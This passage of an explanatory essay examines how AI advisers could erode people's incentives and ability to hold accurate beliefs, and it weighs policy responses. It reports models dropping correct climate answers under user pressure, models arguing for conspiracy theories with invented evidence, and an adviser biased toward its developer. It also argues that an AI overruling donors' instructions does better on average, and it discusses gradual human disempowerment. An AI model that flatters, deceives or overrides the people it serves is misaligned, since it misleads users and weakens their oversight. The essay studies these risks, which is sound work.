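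Forethought describes a harsher version, in which elites stay well informed but keep everyone else misinformed to serve their own ends. AI would let them do this without employing thousands of propagandists, some of whom might refuse to cooperate or might tell the public what was happening.

The opposite is also possible, because power already protects people from their own errors. A billionaire can lose 90% of his fortune and still be rich, and people who want favours from a minister may hesitate to tell him he is wrong. Until now, powerful people have also needed competent subordinates, and have sometimes had to listen to them. Soviet physicists reportedly saved relativity from official condemnation when Stalin needed them to build an atomic bomb, but he would not have needed them if an AI could have built it.

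Forethought suggests that elites who mislead the public might also mislead themselves, because their AI systems could learn from the public information they had corrupted. It doesn't know whether elites are more likely to mislead only the public or themselves as well. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, adds that AI could help people keep false beliefs indefinitely. The people who could afford the most AI could then buy the most convincing defences of their false beliefs.

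Both could be true of the same person. Competition keeps powerful people accurate only about matters where a rival could punish their mistakes. A billionaire might follow his competitors' plans closely while funding a campaign based on a false theory about the causes of poverty. For everyone else, this combination may be worse than either alone, because he would be good at keeping his power but careless in using it.

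### Dependence on whoever trains the advisers

Rosa and Walter both depend on the company that trained their advisers. Finnveden pointed out in *Project ideas* that people's ability to trust an AI developer depends on their own skills and resources. A government that can develop AI itself could check some of a company's claims by repeating key experiments or whole training runs. Someone who doesn't understand the technology, or has no time to look into it, has to rely on the company's track record or on endorsements from people they trust. So even with trustworthy AI, people would still need to know whom to trust. They would make fewer judgements about individual doctors and brokers, but much more would depend on their judgement of one developer.

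Forethought warns that influencing many AI systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people, so anyone who controlled those systems could affect what all their users believe. A company might do this unintentionally, by training its AI partly to increase profits without noticing that this biases what the AI tells people.

Even a small bias could be valuable to the developer and hard for users to detect. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of the event at 65% and places all its users' bets accordingly, while the developer bets against them using the true chance of 60%. If the event happens in 60 of 100 rounds, the developer's wealth grows by 71% relative to its users'. Users who checked the record would struggle to prove the bias, because chance alone often moves the count by five in either direction. Rosa and Walter would receive equally biased advice and lose the same proportion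 of their money.

Competing developers could reduce this danger by letting people compare answers. In his August essay, Finnveden argued that if AI becomes good enough at finding out what is true, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at around the same time, so that they can check one another. The World Bank similarly wants developing countries to avoid becoming more dependent on any single supplier.

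### If people lose influence altogether

Finnveden's concern assumes that people keep their power while AI decides for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose it bit by bit, without any AI deliberately seizing it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to give them a say. If it can tax AI companies' profits instead, it has less reason to.

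Competition would add to the problem. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose ground to one that lets AI decide, so even owners who want to stay in charge would feel pressure to delegate. People's loss of power in one area could then lead to losses in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit lobbying for laws that make replacement easier.

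Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

About 60% of US economic output now pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, Rosa would lose the wages she was saving to catch up with Walter. He would keep his investments, but he might have little say over what the companies he owned did.

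*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption needs defending because AI development relies on power stations, chip factories and investors, which a society in turmoil might not keep supplying. People might also notice this happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that stopping it would be hard because each part of society would be under pressure from the others, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

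Gradual disempowerment would change Finnveden's concern. People's false beliefs can do lasting harm if they keep their power, because AI will competently pursue mistaken goals, but their beliefs have less effect on what happens if they lose it. Accurate beliefs would then matter most early on, while people could still notice that they were losing influence and do something about it. But in relative disempowerment the economy grows and people live comfortably, so those whose AI manages everything well would have little reason to look for a problem.

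In the markets described earlier, competition moved wealth to people with better judgement, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account it moves wealth to those who hand over more decisions to AI, since an owner who overrules a better-informed AI loses money. Sound judgement would then help an owner mainly to recognise when to leave the AI alone.

People might stop learning skills before AI takes over the work that requires them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once companies and workers expect AI to do a job, they have less reason to invest in the human skills it requires, which makes the switch to AI more likely. For example, a student who expects AI to run investment funds by the time she graduates may never learn to read a national budget, even if fund managers still need that skill when she starts her course.

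## How society's shared beliefs could get better or worse

Even an AI that decides well needs people to give it aims, which they choose partly based on what they think is true. A voter might support longer prison sentences because she thinks they reduce crime, and a shareholder might tell his company to leave a country because he expects a war there. An AI could carry out either decision perfectly even if the belief behind it was false. Some aims, such as reducing suffering, depend on almost no factual beliefs, but people rarely give instructions that general. Their factual errors will therefore matter for as long as they vote, own things and give orders.

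### A donor and three kinds of AI

Suppose Helen has $50 million and wants to save children from malaria. Mosquitoes spread malaria, but she believes that people catch it by drinking dirty water, so she tells her AI to spend the money on wells. Suppose also that mosquito nets would save one life for every $5,000 spent, or 10,000 lives in all.

An AI that simply obeys builds the wells quickly and cheaply. Clean water prevents other diseases, so fewer children die, and Helen may conclude that she was right about malaria. She might then urge the health ministry to buy fewer nets. Without AI she would have had to hire doctors and engineers, and one of the doctors would probably have objected.

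A second kind of AI tells Helen about the mosquitoes and asks whether she would prefer nets. This works if she listens, but she loses nothing by refusing, because only the children suffer from her mistake. She can also argue until the AI gives in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), UNESCO and University College London challenged correct climate answers from fifteen AI models. Under repeated pressure, every model eventually adopted the user's false view, though not on every question.

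Developers can influence which of these two kinds they build. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told four models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 did so in 21% and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Developers have since released newer models, and arguing for a falsehood on request is not quite the same as acting on a user's honest mistake.

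A third kind of AI does what Helen would want if she knew the facts, so it buys nets, which is the best result for the children. But if the AI doesn't tell her the facts, she keeps her theory and may repeat it to the health minister. The AI may also have misread her. If she grew up without clean water, she may care about wells for their own sake. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an AI is following Helen's informed wishes or its developer's, since in both cases it departs from what she said.

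This AI does worst when the donor is right and the experts are wrong. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, while most doctors blamed stress and acid. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. If a donor had wanted to support them in 1984, an AI trained on the medical literature of the time might have concluded that an informed donor would rather fund research on acid.

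| What the AI does | If the donor is wrong | If the donor is right and the experts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Carries out the mistake efficiently | Funds the neglected idea |
| Reports the error and asks | Corrects the donor, if the donor listens | May talk the donor out of a good idea |
| Acts on what the donor would want if informed | Follows the evidence, perhaps without telling the donor | Repeats the experts' mistake |

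Suppose the AI is right in 95% of its disagreements with donors. It spends their money well in 5% of these cases if it obeys them, and in 95% if it overrules them. If it asks them first, and a quarter defer to it whether or not it is right, it spends the money well in about 28% of cases. If nine in ten defer, this rises to 86%.

On these numbers, overruling donors is better on average. The main argument for asking them first is that they stay informed and can stop the AI when it is wrong. This matters more when a million donors use the same AI, because it will make the same mistakes for all of them. If donors had relied on human experts who disagreed with one another, someone would still have funded Marshall.

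### Better informed with less effort

How much people learn by asking an AI depends on how readily they accept correction. Learning this way may not take much effort. Someone who spends a weekend watching misleading videos about vaccines works harder than someone who asks a good AI one question, but ends up knowing less. Researchers have tested AI's ability to correct people mainly on conspiracy theories, which are a hard case because believers seldom lose anything by being wrong.

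In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific evidence, while others talked to the AI about something else. Among 2,044 believers, the conversations about the theory reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

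The study's main finding still looks sound, although *Science*, which published it, has since warned readers about errors. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026 and report that the corrected results have the same direction and roughly the same size as the originals. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

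In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, the same three researchers tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). They told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, and roughly halved the length of the AI's answers for a third group. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect, although the experiment could detect only large differences. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 otherwise.

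In the second experiment, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation about the theory, but by only 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it. A single message tailored to the person's belief reduced it about 79% as much as the whole conversation did, so a few minutes of reading can make someone noticeably better informed.

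Conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 11 points even among people with low trust in AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the AI's facts also reduced belief when participants thought they came from a human.

These results count against the view that people cling to a false belief whenever it does them no harm. The participants had no money at stake, yet many changed their minds when they got a good answer to their own evidence. Some of what looks like rational irrationality may just come from never having heard a good reply. But about three-quarters of participants stayed on the same side of the scale. The researchers also recruited the participants and had them talk to a critical AI, whereas someone who loses nothing by being wrong may never start such a conversation.

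AI can also help soon after an event, when little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking to the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation. It also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did. In the Trump case, where few facts were available, the AI more often urged people to be cautious until more was known.

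The later effects were mixed. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months after the first, people who had talked to the AI had about half the odds of thinking the truth about him would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. General belief in conspiracies was about three points lower a month later.

There is less evidence that AI raises political knowledge. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of an AI chatbot that helps people choose how to vote typically gave a rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood politics better, but these ratings were only their own impressions. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) tested people in the United States and India before and after they discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot. It concludes that engagement and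 people's sense of their own ability matter more than the chatbot's explanations. If so, good explanations are of limited use to people who have no reason to engage with them.

Some people ask AI about politics without a researcher prompting them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that politics makes up 3–4% of conversations in two large collections, and that most of these users want information or practical help. Political conversations make up a larger share where governments restrict the media and internet more, so AI may inform people most where accurate information used to be hard to get.

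### Who can tell a good adviser from a bad one?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued against the idea that a rational person relies on her own evidence. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to trust the others. A layperson who judges such questions for herself will usually be wrong more often than one who defers to the physicists. Hardwig's argument implies that deferring to AI is not in itself a bad epistemic practice.

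Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2021) that people who reject climate science mostly reason in the same way as people who accept it. Both groups rely on sources they have some reason to trust, but people who reject the science are surrounded by worse ones, such as fake experts and journals that print anything for a fee. Levy would rather clean up the sources than urge people to think harder. If AI gave everyone excellent sources, each person could put in less effort and still hold more true beliefs.

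But someone must still be able to tell good advisers from bad ones. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can compare their arguments, see whom other experts agree with, look at their credentials, consider who might be biased, and check their track records. Some of these methods work badly with AI.

Experiments in which AI promoted conspiracy theories show the problem with comparing arguments. Costello and colleagues had 1,092 people discuss a theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. People also thought the arguments for the theory were stronger and gave them more new information, even though over a quarter of the AI's checkable claims on that side were false.

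Agreement between experts is useful evidence only if they reached their views separately, as Goldman pointed out. AI models are trained on much of the same text, so five models that agree may all be making the same mistake. A track record is better evidence, and testers can build one for an AI by asking it thousands of questions whose answers they already know, more than any doctor has time to answer. This would work for questions about malaria or government debt, but not for ethical questions, because nobody has a list of correct answers to them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that people could come to depend completely on AI experts in fields they can no longer follow.

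According to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), an AI also differs from human experts because it can put together a view that nobody held before, while a person usually passes on a belief that somebody already holds. *Belief offloading* is the paper's term for cases where a person adopts a belief because of what an AI told her, acts on it, and continues to hold it. The new belief may also change her related beliefs.

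Levy's approach doesn't require everybody to check the advisers. It needs some people who check, and a public that can recognise them.

### AI that supplies reasons for pleasant beliefs

Dan Williams's market for justifications, described earlier, mostly supplies arguments for widely shared beliefs, because a newspaper needs readers. An AI can defend a belief that only one person holds, and answer that person's doubts as they arise. Kahan found that people who reason well are good at defending their group's position, and AI could help people who reason badly do the same.

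The patriotic fund manager could ask an AI for the best case that her government will never default, and never ask for the case against. She would probably enjoy the conversation, since participants found the AI more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more, when it argued for their conspiracy theory than when it argued against it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that training models on people's ratings of their answers may reward the models for manipulating users. It also reports that some studies found tailoring a message to the person made it more persuasive by about three percentage points, while others found little or no gain.

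Two results from the conspiracy experiments are more encouraging. When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that rule. The rule didn't weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. The model could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The researchers also corrected the AI's false claims afterwards, and belief fell below its starting level. People who have been misled can recover quickly if a correction reaches them.

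A filter that blocks views a person finds reprehensible uses their present beliefs to decide what they may hear later. If they are wrong about which views are reprehensible, the filter removes the arguments that could have shown them their mistake. Finnveden fears this kind of lock-in and says that communities could pressure their members to adopt such filters.

People censored what others could read long before AI. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned antislavery pamphlets that had arrived by mail, and southern postmasters stopped delivering such material. A determined southerner could still travel north to read it. An AI assistant that handled all of a person's reading could block far more, and the person might not notice anything was missing.

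Under delegation, people would also lose less by filtering out bad news. For example, one AI could hide bad news about a fund manager's bonds from her while another traded on it.

Filters can lock in beliefs one person at a time, but a society could also lose its chance to agree on whom to trust. On many disputed questions, nobody yet knows which side careful AI investigation will support. Finnveden argues that people on both sides might therefore agree now that certain AI methods are reliable. Once the answers are known, those who dislike them will have a reason to call the methods unreliable.

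In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, so the people who most needed correcting were less inclined to believe ChatGPT.

### How good and bad conditions reinforce themselves

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that small early differences in people's information and tools for reasoning could grow. People who have good ones can recognise and adopt better ones, while people who have bad ones may reject improvements. The paper gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvements that led to further improvements. Its examples of the opposite are cults that make members cut contact with doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as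 evidence of a conspiracy.

AI adds new feedback loops. Errors can pass from one generation of models to the next, as in the model collapse described earlier. Early products also shape what users expect, which affects which later products sell. If people get used to assistants that agree with them, a company that offers a more candid one may find few customers. People might also stay with an early, flawed system because they have come to trust it.

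A small model with invented rules shows how a society could get stuck. People choose each year between an accurate AI adviser and a flattering one. Most ask three acquaintances which adviser they use, and copy the majority. A share k test both advisers against known facts instead and pick the accurate one. If a share s of people use the accurate adviser this year, next year's share is

(1 − k) × (3s² − 2s³) + k

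where 3s² − 2s³ is the chance that at least two of the three acquaintances use the accurate adviser.

| Share who test the advisers (k) | Starting share above which everyone ends up with the accurate adviser | Final share if a society starts below that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 44% | 6% |
| 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 12% | Any start will do | – |

If more than one person in nine (about 11%) tests the advisers, the accurate one always wins eventually, though sometimes slowly. If everyone starts with the flattering adviser, the accurate one takes 26 years to reach half the population when 12% of people test, and five years when 20% do.

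The model connects lock-in to Finnveden's concern about incentives. People are more likely to test an adviser if they would lose something by following a bad one. If delegation removes that risk for some people, and the share who test falls from 12% to 10%, a society that already uses the accurate adviser would notice no change, but one that started with a bad adviser could no longer recover. The model overstates how secure the good outcome is, because it assumes that the accurate adviser stays accurate even if nobody tests it.

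Forethought describes two forces that used to limit how far such changes went. First, the changes required human work, and propagandists could refuse to do it. Second, people adapt when they realise they have been misled. They stop trusting the source and find new ways to check claims. AI could do the propagandists' work, and it could change what people read and hear faster than they can adapt.

People adapt to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. People also seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to an AI. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour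 fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini had argued for it, the share rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though belief rose by 16 to 23 points. These were mock posts, but they suggest falsehoods could spread more slowly than private belief in them.

There are also limits to how much better or worse shared beliefs could get. Some things are unpredictable, however good the tools. People aren't infinitely suggestible either, and they can compare what they hear with events or with what people in other countries say. Forethought still thinks conditions could become much better or much worse than they have ever been. In a footnote, it suggests that the bad extreme may be easier to reach by this route, because employers and governments might react too slowly as people withdrew into separate AI bubbles.

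Yang and colleagues reach a similar view from the emerging evidence. They name three main ways AI could make a society's beliefs worse: persuasion and manipulation, people handing their thinking over to AI, and feedback loops. They expect each to amplify the others. For example, what a misled person writes may help train the next model. They report that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike and might later split people into separate groups. They also think AI could improve people's beliefs more than any earlier tool, but that this won't happen by default.

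### What weaker incentives would change

Most of these dangers don't depend on people having weaker incentives to be right. A government would use AI for propaganda even if every citizen still lost money by being wrong, and a few AI models would still spread the same mistakes to millions of people. The loss of general knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model doesn't depend on weaker incentives either.

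| Outcome | Would it happen if errors still hurt people as much as now? | What weaker incentives would add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments use AI to persuade | Yes | People check fewer of the claims |
| Models flatter users or give in to them | Yes | Fewer users want a franker model |
| Many people get the same error from the same model | Yes | Fewer people look for the error |
| Models learn from earlier models' mistakes | Yes | Probably little |
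| People ask AI to defend pleasant beliefs | Yes, if the belief is already harmless to them | They can also afford false beliefs about their own money and work |
| People filter out corrections | Partly | They no longer lose money by missing useful news |
| Too few people test the advisers | Perhaps, if testing is hard | People who used to test for their own protection stop |

Weaker incentives would matter most in the last three rows. People in finance and business could then be wrong without consequences, as people in politics already can, and some of the people who now find mistakes for everyone else would stop doing so.

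Helen would have been wrong about malaria anyway since, like a voter who is wrong about tariffs, she didn't stand to lose money by it. But she made her fortune in manufacturing, where mistakes about metals or customers could have ruined her. If AI runs the factories, the next generation of donors may make their fortunes without ever having to be right about anything.

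## Proposals for keeping up the incentive to believe well

If AI runs people's factories and funds well, one way to keep the owners careful is to give them something else to lose by being wrong. Other proposals aim to keep people thinking even when errors don't hurt them, to protect shared knowledge, or to limit the harm from bad beliefs. Almost none of these proposals were designed to address Finnveden's concern, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

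### Keeping errors costly

Christiano wants AI to take over most competition for power, but he hopes societies can agree to keep some "safe" forms of competition. His example is states that compete to be great places to live instead of fighting wars. A government with false beliefs about schools or crime would lose residents, and their taxes, to better-run neighbours. Ilya Somin has argued that people also have more reason to inform themselves when choosing where to live than when voting, because a family that moves gets the government it chose.

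About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, so people act on large differences between governments. East Germany responded by building the Berlin Wall. A state that is losing a peaceful competition can close its borders, and agreements about safe competition would need some way to prevent that. Moving is also expensive, which gives states more reason to please people rich enough to leave. If AI ran the schools and hospitals well, few residents would move away over their ministers' false beliefs.

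*Prediction markets* would make errors costly on questions that no share price covers. In such a market, a contract might pay $1 if a certain government defaults this year. If it sells for 10 cents, traders put the chance at about 10%, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared an election market run by the University of Iowa with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that early polls exaggerate leads in a predictable way, and that polls adjusted for this were more accurate than the market.

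AI traders are a bigger problem. If they forecast better than people do, people who bet against them will lose money and stop, and prices would then be accurate without anyone having to understand the subject. Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought already cited a paper reporting that a group of language models could rival the accuracy of a human crowd, and mentioned a bots-only forecasting series.

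Organisers of forecasting contests could exclude AI, as professional Go tournaments do. But a referee can't easily supervise the weeks of research at home that someone may need to judge whether a government will default. Organisers could instead supervise a shorter contest, in which people get a file of documents and an afternoon to read it.

Paying people for accuracy would be expensive. When AI makes nine-tenths of the fund manager's decisions, studying is worth $500 to her and costs her $1,000. Studying also lowers her risk of error by five percentage points, so a prize for being right would have to be $10,000 to cover the $500 gap. If studying raised her accuracy from 80% to 85%, the sponsor would pay her $8,500 on average for that improvement.

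Citizens' assemblies give each member much more influence than a voter has. The members, chosen by lot, hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on it. British Columbia's assembly of 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution to permit abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

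The voter described earlier had one chance in ten million of deciding an election worth $10,000 to her, so voting well was worth a tenth of a cent. Suppose she is instead one of 99 assembly members who decide by majority. If each of the other 98 is equally likely to vote either way, she has an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, and voting well is worth $800 to her. If each of the others has a 60% chance of supporting the same side, her chance falls to 1.1% and the value to about $110, which would still justify some evenings of reading.

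She could still ask an AI how to vote, though she might struggle to defend a view she didn't understand when other members questioned her. Governments also often keep the final decision, which makes her vote matter less. The most serious limitation is scale, because giving everyone in a country of 50 million adults one turn in 60 years would take about 8,300 assemblies of 100 people every year. Towns and school districts might manage something like that, but a national assembly would leave nearly everyone's incentives unchanged.

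### Making people think before they see the answer

Software can ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on 199 people choosing substitute ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the AI's advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy thinking benefited most, so the method may help least with those most inclined to stop thinking.

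Asking people to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's can also make them too independent. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. With a very accurate AI, this independence would lead to more mistakes.

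Thinking through every recommendation also takes time. An investor who gets forty in a morning would need two hours to spend three minutes on each. If the software picked four at random and asked for her view before showing the AI's, she would need only twelve minutes. She would have some reason to follow the subject if her firm kept a record of her answers.

Software could also decide when a person's attention matters most. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an AI agent should recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to question it or ask a person to check. They want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, than on drafting an email. This would save people time, but the AI would decide when they needed to think.

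### Training and licences

People who need a qualification have to learn, however good AI becomes. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training.

A licence shows that someone once learned the subject. The doctors who found fewer growths after their hospitals introduced AI were already qualified, so a single examination at the start of a career is not enough. Airline pilots must keep passing simulator tests, but in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration still reported more errors in manual flying and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The earlier evidence on programmers who entered supervised contests suggests that repeated tests without AI may work better, although the contests may just have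 attracted people who were already keen to learn.

Licensing also raises prices and keeps people out of jobs. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers with licences earned about 18% more than similar workers without them. If a cheap AI could do the work well, customers would be paying partly to keep the professional's knowledge up to date. That may be worthwhile for surgeons, who have to take over when a machine fails, but it is harder to justify for tax advisers. People can also own a company or run a ministry without a licence.

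### Legal duties to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its abilities and limits, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists other requirements, including that overseers can decide when to disregard, override or stop the system. The Act's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

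These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. It also weakened a duty that already applied to nearly all companies that develop or use AI. Previously they had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One reason the EU gave was the burden on small firms.

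| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Oversee AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, exams and loans | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversee AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules mostly do not apply to systems already in use before these dates unless someone significantly changes their design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

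The law also does not cover the people whose incentives would change most. Its list of sensitive uses omits trading by investment funds, and it exempts military AI, so a fund manager or a general could delegate everything to AI without breaching it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the oversight rule will work well even where it applies. The Act makes developers responsible for keeping overseers aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But workload, training and the working environment, which the employer controls, also contribute to the bias. Developers might only display a warning. A court would struggle to establish that the bias had affected a decision, because one wrong approval may be an honest mistake, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Developers might also protect themselves by encouraging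 overseers to distrust the AI, which would lead people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and to hold both developers and employers accountable.

In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a human oversees it. Requiring oversight could make matters worse if it reassures the public while the overseer approves everything.

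Inspectors could test whether people check an AI's recommendations by planting errors. Airport security software already inserts images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. A regulator could slip false recommendations into loan officers' queues and cancel them before they affected anyone. Officers who missed too many would need retraining or lose their jobs, so all officers would have a reason to check even if the AI almost never made a mistake. But they might learn to spot only the kind of error that inspectors plant.

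### Limiting how accurate AI advice can be

Acemoglu and colleagues offer the most drastic proposal. Because accurate advice discourages learning in their model, a regulator could deliberately add random errors to the advice. If the AI's own advice has precision τ and the added errors have precision κ, users receive advice of precision

1 ÷ (1 ÷ τ + 1 ÷ κ)

Under the policy, the regulator first withholds AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It then allows the advice back, but permanently limits its precision to the level that maximizes people's long-run welfare.

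The first phase is necessary only if general knowledge has already fallen so low that it would keep falling even with the limit in place. In the earlier example with an effort elasticity of 5, general knowledge collapses if it drops below about 0.015 without AI advice, or below about 0.25 with it. A society whose knowledge had fallen to 0.1 could withhold the advice until knowledge passed 0.25, then safely bring the same AI back. If knowledge had already fallen below 0.015, even a total ban would not prevent the collapse.

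The next table shows the effects of different policies in the main worked example, where the elasticity is 1, so recovery doesn't require a ban. The AI has a precision of 8, and general knowledge starts at its pre-AI level. The best long-run limit is then a precision of about 1.5.

| Policy | People who get both parts right at first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 69% | 69% |
| Unlimited AI advice | 95% | 37% |
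| AI advice limited to a precision of 1.5 | 85% | 78% |
| Unlimited advice, pooling twice as effective | 95% | 46% |
| Unlimited advice, pooling 20 times as effective | 95% | 78% |

The limit would eventually do a lot of good, but people alive today would get worse advice for the benefit of their descendants. In medicine, some would die of illnesses that the AI could have diagnosed correctly. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the harm done during a temporary ban does not affect their result, even if the ban lasts for generations.

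A regulator would also need figures that nobody has. For very large communities in the model, the best limit approaches 1/α times the precision at which knowledge collapses. If the elasticity is 5, α is 1.2, so setting the limit a fifth too high would bring knowledge in such a community to the edge of collapse. If AI adds substantially to general knowledge, the best limit could be much higher, or a limit might be unnecessary.

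### Would countries agree to a limit?

Kallel and El Louadi call the proposal politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. Governments would have to agree on a limit, but accuracy has many dimensions and is hard to define. Inspectors in one country also can't easily check models in another, and a country that leads in AI would have little interest in limiting it.

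A country that limited AI accuracy on its own would be at a competitive disadvantage. In the betting market described earlier, a trader whose estimate was ten percentage points too high ended up with about a third as much money as an accurate rival. If the limit caused errors of that size, investors would move their money abroad or secretly use a foreign AI.

Kallel and El Louadi are more hopeful about warnings like those on medicines and about rules for particular professions, many of which already restrict how people may give advice. Schools can go further without an international agreement. The tutor that gave Turkish pupils hints instead of answers in effect limited AI advice. This limit is easier to defend than one that only helps later generations, because the pupils themselves benefited. However, they could still get around it by using an ordinary chatbot at home.

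### Sharing what people learn

The alternative is to pool human knowledge better, which always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The MIT Stone Center lists public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways to do it. Countries can do this without an agreement, because a country that builds a good public archive benefits even if no other country builds one.

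Kallel and El Louadi prefer this option, and it is the easier one to adopt. But if AI advice became very accurate, people would learn so little that sharing it with twice as many others would raise their long-run success rate only from 37% to 46% (see table). Pooling would have to become about 20 times as effective to match the best limit on accuracy, compared with about 2.4 times at an AI precision of 4. Better pooling therefore works best if societies begin while people still have knowledge to share.

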